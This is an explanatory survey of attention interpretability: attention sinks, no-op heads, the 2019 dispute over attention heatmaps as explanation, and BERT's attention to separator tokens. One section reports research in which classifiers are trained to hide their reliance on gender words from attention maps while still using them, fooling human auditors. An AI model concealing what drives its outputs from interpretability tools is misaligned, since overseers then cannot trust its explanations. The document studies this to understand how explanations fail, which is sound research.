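# Salient attention patterns and activations that carry no functional weight

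## How attention works and what it means for a pattern to have a function

An activation is a number that a neural network computes on the way from input to output, and an attention weight is the share of attention that one piece of the input gives to another. A *salient pattern* is an attention weight or an activation that stands out by its size or by how it looks in a plot. For example, one word of a sentence may draw nearly all the attention in a layer, or one activation may be a thousand times larger than the typical value around it. The *functional weight* of a pattern is how much a specified output of the model changes when an experimenter alters the pattern, compared with a matched control. Since 2019 researchers have documented many highly salient patterns with almost no functional weight. They have also found patterns that carry no information, even though the model performs badly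 without them.

People who look inside models have usually, and understandably, assumed that salient patterns are important. Attention weights form an explicit map from each word to the others. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), such maps look rather like human reading, and early studies found some that matched grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Large activations seem important because a network adds and multiplies numbers, and a large number usually changes a sum more than a small one does.

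### Tokens and the residual stream

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small patches in an image. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes updates from these vectors and adds them to the vectors.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds the opposite. So a part of the model that adds a vector close to zero at some token has done almost nothing there, even if its activity stands out in a plot.

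In the Llama family of language models, the standard case in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Before each block, the model rescales the vector to a fixed length. A single enormous entry therefore makes all the other entries of that vector small by the time a block receives them, so a large activation can have an effect even if no later computation uses its exact value.

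### The attention formula

An attention block has several attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its result to the residual stream. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector, each with its own learned matrix. The query of token i and the key of token j determine how much attention i gives to j. The value of token j is what the head takes from j.

In detail, the head forms the dot product of the query q_i with each key k_j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides it by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns these scores into attention weights:

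A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The output of the head for token i is the sum of the value vectors in proportion to those weights:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

A learned output matrix maps o_i into the residual stream. For simplicity, the value vectors below include its effect. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to.

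In the attention formula, the weights are separate from the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head takes information from is independent of what it takes from them. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls the weights the routing and the values the reads. An attention map plots only the routing and leaves out the values that the weights multiply.

The other feature is that softmax makes the weights for each token sum to exactly 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention at every token, even when it has nothing to add. A head that links verbs to their objects must still put its attention somewhere when the current token is a comma. Wang describes this as an inability to abstain. Trained models commonly work around this by placing the unwanted attention on one fixed token, usually the first, and learning to make that token's value vector small. A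 token that draws a very large share of attention from many others in this way, regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in a small GPT-2-style language model trained for the study, the first token received more attention than any other in 53% of query-head pairs.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are necessary for one simple task, in which the model should act only when a trigger is present. Any single-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must place nearly all its attention on a fixed token at every position without the trigger. This is not true of a variant called ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1. The theorem covers only one layer and one constructed task, so it makes sinks in large models unsurprising but does not show that each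 of them arises for this reason.

Some recent models relax the constraint. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. Both changes let a head produce a small output without concentrating its attention on a real token.

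### A worked example

At a token late in a sentence, a head with standard attention might give 0.95 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has a norm (length) of 0.02, and the remaining 0.05 to a word whose value vector has a norm of 1. On an attention map, the first token is bright and the word is nearly invisible.

The first token contributes a vector of length 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the word contributes one of length 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The word adds more than two and a half times as much, even though it gets a nineteenth of the attention. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring this product, the norm of the weighted vector, instead of the weight alone.

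The figures above are invented, but real models show similar ones. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied models that answer questions about images, where engineers use attention maps to decide which part of a picture to enlarge or which tokens to discard. In four of these models, a few image tokens outside the object being asked about received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where the effect was strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the norm of the attention output. In the Gemma-4 models, however, image tokens that received a comparable share of attention had values of ordinary size and dominated the output of their layers. The attention weights alone do not distinguish the two cases.

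A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the two contributions in the worked example have a combined length of at most 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this inequality to explain how attention to tokens with small values approximates a *no-op*, an operation that leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. The term comes from the processor instruction that does nothing, and *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) applied it to attention heads. Whether a contribution is negligible depends on what it is compared with. The first token's 0.019 is more than a quarter of the 0.069, so it is not negligible within this head, but it is negligible compared with the vector of length 1 that the head would add if it attended to the word alone.

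If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token and its output is small, that token's value must also be small. Large values could in principle cancel to give a small output, but Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that strong concentration leaves little room for this. If one token holds at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ, then that token's value is no longer than (δ + εV) / (1 − ε). With the numbers above, where the token holds 95% of the attention, this bound is 0.119 / 0.95, or about 0.125.

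If the head cannot attend to the first token, softmax shifts that token's attention to whatever is left. The word's weight and contribution both rise from 0.05 to 1, a factor of twenty. Fu and colleagues give the general rule that if the sink (here, the first token) has a value of zero and a weight of a, the head's output equals (1 − a) times what it would be without the sink. The attention on the first token therefore controls the strength of the head's output. At a weight of 0.95, the output is only 5% of what it would be with the token blocked.

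### Three meanings of "does nothing"

Researchers use *ablation* to find out what a component contributes. They remove or replace its contribution and measure what changes. (What to replace it with is a separate question that belongs with the standards of evidence.) The worked example allows three ablations. The table gives the length of the head's output after each one and how far the output moved, assuming that the two value vectors are at right angles.

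| Edit | Length of output | Distance from unedited output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 0 |
| Set the first token's value to zero, keep the weights | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| Set the output of the whole head to zero | 0 | 0.053 |
| Block attention to the first token | 1.000 | 0.950 |

Someone who reports that the pattern "does nothing" could mean any of three things:

- **The attended token adds nothing.** Its value could be zero and little would change.
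- **The whole head can go.** Its output could be zero, on this input, and little would change.
- **The routing can go.** The head could be kept from attending to the token, and little would change.

In the example, the claim about the token is roughly true, but the claim about the routing is false. Blocking attention to the first token changes the output fifty times as much as zeroing the token's value. This attention carries almost no information, but it keeps the head's output small.

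The same split appears in trained models. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues picked out sinks whose small values suggested a no-op. Setting the value of such a sink to zero, or replacing it with the value of a sink from another image, changed the final representation of the image patches very little. Removing the attention to the sink was substantially more disruptive. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in language models, where a head without a sink adds useless noise to the residual stream and makes the model's predictions worse.

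Whether the whole head can be removed depends on the input. The head in the example outputs almost nothing at one token, but at another it might give the word 0.95 of its attention and the first token the rest. Fesser and colleagues isolated this behavior in a toy task. A single head had to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and reproduce all other tokens unchanged, which a head that always outputs zero could not do. During training, the head learned to use a sink with a value near zero, and only the flagged tokens attended to it. Removing the head because it output almost nothing on a sample of flagged tokens would break the task.

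Zeroing a token's value can do more harm than blocking the token, the reverse of the order in the table. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined π0.5, a model that controls a robot in simulated household tasks. The model's input begins with a fixed start token that, like a typical sink, draws heavy attention and has a small value. Setting that value to zero shifted the planned actions by a median of 0.238 on the paper's measure, while blocking the token shifted them by only 0.036. Swapping in the start token's value from a different scene shifted them by 0.003. The value therefore carries almost no information about the scene and acts as a constant that the model adds whatever the robot sees. A small norm is a reason to suspect a no-op, but it does not prove one.

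### Output, edit and control

The definition of functional weight does not specify the output, the edit or the control, so experimenters must choose them. Any of these choices can make an experiment go wrong or mislead its readers.

Whether removing part of a model appears to matter can depend on which output is measured. Fu and colleagues set the value of the first token to zero in every head of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 87.64 to 87.57, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of multiple-choice questions, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Someone who tested only on GSM8K would have called the value useless. The paper calls the overall loss negligible, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-8B, since its average over nine tests fell from 70.36 to 64.10. The description fits the larger Qwen3-14B better, since its average fell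 from 66.91 to 65.90.

Which heads are edited matters as much. When Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value only in heads that gave that token more than 0.75 of their attention on average, Qwen3-8B's average score stayed at 70.38. So the first token's value is dispensable in heads with a strong sink, but it is needed in at least some of the others.

A pattern can also have functional weight without helping the model. In the robot model, zeroing the value of the start token changed the actions a good deal and improved them. Successes rose from 107 to 140 out of 250 attempts in one run, and by 6 percentage points in a second.

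Almost any interference with a network changes its output, so a change means little without a comparison. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) makes this comparison for four heads in GPT-2 whose attention links verbs to their subjects. The experimenters force the heads to attend only to the true subject, or only to a distracting noun, and measure how much the model's preference between continuations shifts. They then do the same to four other heads picked at random. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence that the syntax heads have a special role.

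Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison between tokens. Earlier work had singled out the first and last of the 50 action tokens in the robot's plan because they drew extra attention. Replacing the direction of their values with that from another scene lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points, while the same replacement at the third and fourth tokens lowered it by 28.4 points. Part of this gap may reflect which actions the robot performs, because it carries out only the first five before it plans again. Those five include the third and fourth tokens but not the last.

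## Attention heatmaps in text classifiers: the dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers had a single attention layer near the end. The layer gave each word a weight, and researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap, with the highest-weighted words shaded darkest. They commonly took these words to be the reason for the model's decision. In 2019 several groups tested this interpretation by altering the weights, and they disagreed about what the results meant.

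Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. A *faithful explanation* reflects how the model reached its output, while a *plausible explanation* convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. If a classifier calls a film review negative and the heatmap darkens the word "waste", almost anyone will find the map plausible. But nobody can tell from the map alone whether it is faithful, because that depends on whether and how the model used the word.

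### Two premises about faithful attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters (the agreement premise), and that a different set of weights should give a different prediction (the counterfactual premise). They reasoned that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, there is no more reason to accept one as the explanation than the other.

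Jain and Wallace's main classifiers used an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running state. The LSTM ran in both directions, so each word's vector h_t also carried information about the surrounding words. The attention layer gave each vector a weight α_t, and the final layer computed the prediction from the weighted sum Σ_t α_t h_t, in which h_t serves the same function as a value vector in a transformer. For comparison, they also trained simpler classifiers in which each word's vector depended on that word alone. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding a diabetes diagnosis in hospital notes, and answering questions about a passage.

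### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two standard measures of a word's importance. The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second is leave-one-out importance, which is how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

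In the LSTM classifiers, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, and between attention and leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. In the simpler classifiers, attention agreed with gradients much more closely, with means from 0.48 to 0.84. On posts about hockey, for example, the mean was 0.13 with the LSTM classifier and 0.66 with the simpler one.

A low τ can be misleading. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace accept this but argue that such noise should affect every comparison equally, yet τ between gradients and leave-one-out was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than τ between attention and either one. They could not rule out that attention ranks the few most important words correctly and misorders only the rest.

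The gap between the two kinds of classifier suggests where the problem comes from. In the LSTM classifiers, the weight shown on the word "waste" is the weight on a vector that may contain information from the whole review. Because a heatmap displays this weight over a single word, it could correctly show the weight on each vector and still misrepresent how much each word matters.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the vectors, if not the words, that matter to a classifier's decision. They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and reran only the final layer. The earlier layers mix information between words, but the test did not involve them, so this mixing could not count against attention.

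The most attended item mattered more than others. One classifier sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and attended to whole sentences. Erasing the most attended sentence changed the predicted topic in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. The prediction therefore stayed the same in about nine cases out of ten, although the questions averaged only six sentences. Redundancy probably explains much of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, in which case no single sentence is necessary even if the model uses all of them.

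Serrano and Smith dealt with redundancy by erasing items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. Ranking by attention did better than a random order but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model where an LSTM-like or convolutional network mixed the words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

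Without the mixing network, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits what Jain and Wallace found in their simpler classifiers. Even without mixing, multiplying each weight by its gradient often found a smaller set of items whose erasure changed the decision than attention alone did. So mixing accounts for much of the failure, but some of it comes from reading a weight without considering how the final layer uses the item.

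### Different weights, same prediction

To test the counterfactual premise, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was small even when one word had held most of the attention. For example, the classifier gave heavy attention to the word "waste" in a film review that it scored at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, but shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

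They also searched for *adversarial* attention: weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged (within 0.01 for text classification). For the same review, they found weights that highlighted the word "was" and gave the same score of 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that share no word. The search often found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. The main exception was texts that the classifier marked as showing diabetes. A few words in those texts nearly decide the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

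The search succeeds easily because many different attention maps give the same prediction. In a classifier with two classes, the final layer reduces each word vector to a score s_t, and the prediction depends only on the sum Σ_t α_t s_t. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 0 and 1. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a sum of 1, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. These two maps are as far apart as two maps can be, but the prediction is identical. Reviews in one of the film datasets average 179 words. A review of that length has 178 weights that can vary freely, and keeping the prediction fixed imposes only one condition on them.

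In the three-word example, the first word supplies the whole sum under the original weights, and this remains true even though the other map exists. Adversarial attention is therefore weaker evidence against attention as explanation than it seems.

The shuffles are better evidence, because nobody chose them to preserve the prediction. In the example, a random shuffle would change the sum two times out of three. If most of a hundred shuffles leave a prediction about the same, either the word scores are nearly equal or the sum is so extreme that moderate changes to it do not noticeably affect the prediction. In both cases, the distribution of attention has little functional weight for that prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites Tutek and Šnajder's finding that all the words in such classifiers have roughly the same influence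 on the prediction, which supports the first explanation.

### The reply and its tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but disputed the counterfactual ones. They objected that the component that produces attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had run a separate search for each text and inserted weights that no trained model had produced. They also argued that an explanation need not be unique, and that attention offers "an explanation, not *the* explanation". Finally, nobody had measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so it was unclear how unusual the adversarial weights were.

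Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests to fill these gaps, all on LSTM classifiers with two classes. The simplest replaced learned attention with equal weights for all words and retrained the model. On two news datasets, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, hardly changed, going from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate, since attention cannot explain much where the task does not need it. That is reasonable for their purpose, but heatmaps of these classifiers would not have warned a researcher that the task did not need learned attention. The test also cannot establish whether the original model relied on its attention weights, because the retrained model could have learned to make up for the missing attention.

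As a baseline, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. Attention was similar across the models on short film reviews (the SST dataset). On hospital notes that the classifier marked as free of diabetes, it varied widely even without an adversarial search for different attention weights, so the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there are weaker evidence against attention as explanation.

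Next they trained an adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to reproduce the original model's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original's. It was trained to minimize the difference in predictions minus λ times the divergence between the two models' attention weights, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ.

The last test used a simple model that processes each word without information from its neighbors. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this model use attention weights from elsewhere and compared its scores. If weights learned by an LSTM single out informative words, they should help the simple model too. The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets they kept.

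| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | LSTM, trained adversary | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
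| SST (short film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The adversaries in the fourth column are the best of those whose attention differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. They lost almost no accuracy. When training pushed attention further from the original's on the long film reviews, the distance rose to 0.615 and the F1 score was still 0.905. On diabetes, at a comparable distance of 0.646, the F1 score fell much further, to 0.690.

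Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. They were right about the size of the effect, but the results from their own adversarial model on film reviews confirm the basic claim. Those results also avoid the flaw they had objected to, because a coherent trained model produced both the predictions and the very different attention map.

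They emphasized the last two columns. On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much worse guides for the simple model than the learned ones, which they took as a sign that ordinary training captures something real about the words. The result refutes the view that learned weights are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the weights mark informative words, not that the LSTM depended on those words. An adversarial LSTM can also move the information from "waste" into the vector of a neighboring word and attend to that. Its weights would then be useless to a model that sees only the neighboring word, even though the LSTM really used them.

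### Heatmaps that hide the words a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that models can learn to give little attention to words they still use. They chose words that a model needs for its task and penalized attention to them during training. The penalty is −λ log(1 − m), where m is the total attention on these words. It is zero when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1. The models learned their attention weights under this penalty, so the objection that weights were inserted from outside does not apply.

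In one task, the model distinguished surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the penalized words were those that indicated gender. Pruthi and colleagues had reduced the number of female surgeons and male non-surgeons in the data, so that gender helped predict the occupation. In another task, the model identified gender itself, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. In a third, it judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty covered the entire review. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the share of attention on the penalized words in brackets. For BERT, a transformer, this is the share in the head that attended to them most.

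| Task and model | Words deleted | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3%) | 96.4 (0.08%) |
| Gender, LSTM | 63.3 | 100 (96.8%) | 100 (under 0.000001%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 (96.2%) | 90.7 (under 0.01%) |
| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7%) | 60.6 (0.04%) |

In the top three rows, attention on the words fell almost to zero, but accuracy stayed well above the best the models could reach without them, so the models must still have used the words. The LSTM failed on the sentiment task, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect it was too small to hide the review and classify it at the same time.

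Pruthi and colleagues also traced how the models still used the penalized gender words. When they set the attention on these words to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases, so it had already passed the information to neighboring words. A simpler model that could not pass information between words fell to about 50%. It had lengthened the vectors of the penalized words, so that even a tiny attention weight let them make a useful contribution. An attention sink with a small value vector is the opposite case, because it receives a large weight but contributes little.

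Human readers also missed the hidden words. Three graduate students looked at 50 heatmaps from each of three versions of the surgeon-or-physician model and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalized attention. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the penalized maps 2.67 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, because they usually put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three readers is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

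The penalty forced this model to hide words, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training does the same. But an auditor who receives only a model and its heatmaps cannot know which objective the developer used. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee sensible heatmaps either. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Bai and colleagues in which the same meaningless tokens appear in every document of a training set. Some of these tokens can end up with vectors that resemble those of words like "good", and they then receive attention although they carry almost no information for the task.

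### What survives of the premises

Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted the premise that a good explanation should agree with other explanation methods, but later work weakened it. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with five other methods, including LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a linear formula to the resulting predictions. As Bibal and colleagues report, the methods agreed only slightly with one another, and the paper concluded that agreement should not be used to test an explanation. If gradients and LIME also disagree, a low correlation with one of them does not show that attention is a bad explanation. Jain and Wallace's result remains informative for LSTM classifiers, where the other two measures largely agreed, but it does not by itself generalize to other models.

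A faithful explanation need not be the only one that fits the prediction, as the three-word example shows, so that part of the counterfactual premise is wrong. The premise's weaker claim is correct: if changing a model's attention weights leaves its output the same, the way the attention was distributed does not explain that output. By this standard, the shuffling and erasure experiments count against many heatmaps, provided they meet the general standards for interventions. Pruthi and colleagues add that a model can rely heavily on a word that gets no visible attention, so a pale word is no safer to interpret than a dark one.

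How much the weights matter also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues cite experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which changing the weights had little effect on classifiers of a single text but did much more damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts. Pruthi and colleagues saw something similar in English-to-German translation, where replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. The classifiers at the center of the dispute were thus an unusually favorable case for the critics, because one text often contains many clues to a single answer.

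### Signs, sums and deletions in transformers

A transformer has many heads in many layers, so anyone who wants one heatmap must first combine them, for instance by averaging over heads or by taking the largest weight. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoided most of this difficulty by working out the exact formulas for a transformer classifier with only one layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output f with respect to the input vector e_t of word t is

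∇f = α_t W_vᵀ w + (α_t / √d) · [w · (v_t − v̄)] · W_kᵀ q

Here w holds the weights of the final layer, W_v and W_k are the value and key matrices, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The other symbols are those of the attention formula. The first term describes how changing the word would alter its value vector, and the second describes how it would shift attention toward or away from the word.

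Both terms are proportional to α_t, which explains why attention correlates with gradients to some extent. But both also contain w, which attention maps omit. If the final layer ignores the direction of a word's value vector, so that w · v_t = 0, the word adds nothing to the output, however much attention it gets. Lopardo and colleagues show that LIME scores do depend on w · v_t. The score for a word that occurs once is approximately 1.5 × w · (α_t v_t − α_h v_h), where α_h and v_h are the weight and value of the placeholder that replaces the deleted word.

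The formula also shows that a word can count against the prediction, since w · v_t can be negative. Attention weights can't show this because they are never negative. In one of their examples, a sentiment model processed a text containing the words "popular" and "questionable". All the methods rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it pushed toward a negative prediction. Attention ranked "popular" highest. The norm-weighted attention discussed with BERT's separator tokens has the same limitation, because a length is never negative either.

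In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) remove the input feature with the largest explanation weight and check whether the model's confidence in its answer moves in the direction that the weight's sign implies. If a feature has a large positive weight and the model becomes more confident without it, the explanation violates faithfulness. They applied this test to nine explanation methods on six tasks, including questions about images. On those questions, strongly attended regions often lowered the model's confidence in its answer.

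Raw attention and norm-weighted attention did worst, and methods that multiply attention by a gradient did much better. This ranking is partly a result of the test's design, because a method that never gives a negative weight must fail whenever its top feature counts against the answer, even if it has measured the size of the effect correctly. The practical warning still holds, because people who read heatmaps assume the dark regions support the answer. Liu and colleagues also found that the standard tests of faithfulness fail to detect such errors because they measure only the size of effects.

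A more basic limit of every heatmap is that it gives each word one number, which suggests that the output is a sum of separate contributions. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that no single-layer transformer can compute such a sum for all texts up to a given length, except in trivial cases. The proof uses texts that consist of one word repeated. In an additive model, each further copy adds its own score to the total. Attention instead takes an average, and an average of identical values doesn't change when another copy is added. A sum could still approximate the model well near one particular text, which is all that LIME attempts.

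*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revisits Jain and Wallace's comparison with leave-one-out, using BERT. It tests attention rollout rather than raw attention weights. Rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. The paper compares rollout with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and with two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Where attention weights multiply values, AttnLRP splits the credit equally between them, while CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the values.

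The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out importance and its removal score. The removal score is higher when removing the words rated most important lowers the output quickly and removing those rated least important lowers it slowly.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
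| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout barely correlates with leave-one-out, and integrated gradients do no better. Integrated gradients also have lower removal scores than rollout on both datasets. Rollout's weak correlation seems to confirm the 2019 verdict that attention is unreliable, but the old contrast with reliable gradients does not hold in BERT. On SST, the correlation more than doubles when all the credit is assigned to the values, each still multiplied by its attention weight. This fits the distinction between routing and what a head takes from a token.

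Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On the long IMDb reviews, both LRP methods are far better than leave-one-out at finding words whose joint removal changes the output. Redundancy is again the likely reason, since deleting one of several similar clues has little effect.

LRP has a different defect because its scores can depend on the order of a network's operations even when the function is the same. You et al. give the example of the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP's credit-splitting rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each number in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero, but these scores add up to three times the output.

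### Remaining disagreements

Neither side of the 2019 dispute now has reason to treat a raw attention weight as proof that a word caused an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against treating attention as the one true explanation of a decision, and their critics have no good answer to the evidence that learned weights usually carry some information about which words matter. The remaining disagreements are about what to do with weights that are only partly informative.

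Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone should try to make attention faithful when gradient and deletion methods already exist. Bibal and colleagues answer that models learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if it also explained them. They add that the dispute has led to improved forms of attention. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their word vectors distinct and obtained attention maps that were more faithful and more plausible. Another attempted fix, concentrating attention on fewer words, makes a map easier to read, but Meister and colleagues found that it generally lowers the map's agreement with other measures.

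Some researchers instead train attention to match the words that people highlight. Bibal and colleagues recommend this where users need plausible explanations, and report that it often also improves accuracy. The method typically adds a penalty for the distance between the model's attention and a person's. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary used the same kind of term with the opposite sign, and Pruthi and colleagues showed that a penalty on attention can make the map a poor guide to the words a model uses. A map trained to match human highlights therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness, but researchers do not agree on what that test should be. They have compared attention with gradients, LIME and leave-one-out, each of which has known failures.

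Two 2026 studies of large language models found the same gap between attention and behavior. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message meant to change a malfunctioning model's behavior. The message that drew the most attention had no effect, and the only one that worked ranked third in attention. The comparison used a matched set of only 36 cases. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models were told not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed, while the attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. However, both studies averaged attention over heads, which could have hidden a difference confined to a few heads.

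## BERT's attention to separator tokens

In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, much of the attention goes to the separator token, which has no meaning. BERT takes one or two passages as input, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. It learned from English text by filling in hidden words and judging whether the second passage followed the first. Unlike most language models, it lets every token attend to all the others, including later ones.

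Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads on 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with most pairs totaling 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separators. Each input contained two separators, so they would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it had been spread evenly. Heads in early layers often attended to the classification token, those in middle layers to the separators, and those in late layers to periods and commas.

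### The no-op hypothesis and its gradient test

BERT's separator tokens give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. This led Clark and colleagues to doubt that each separator gathers a summary of its passage for other heads to use, since a token that does so should attend widely over the passage.

Based on the behavior of specialized heads, Clark and colleagues speculated instead that heads attend to the separator as a "no-op" when their function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs. Excluding special tokens, this head picked out the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. Words that are not nouns, which are rarely the object of a verb, mostly attend to the separator in this head.

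"What Does BERT Look At?" tested whether attention to separator tokens affects BERT's output by computing the gradient of the model's error on hidden words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separators becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small. The paper concluded that attending more or less to the separators would not substantially change BERT's output.

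The attention formula shows that this conclusion is too broad. The gradient of the error L with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂A_ij = (∂L/∂o_i) · v_j

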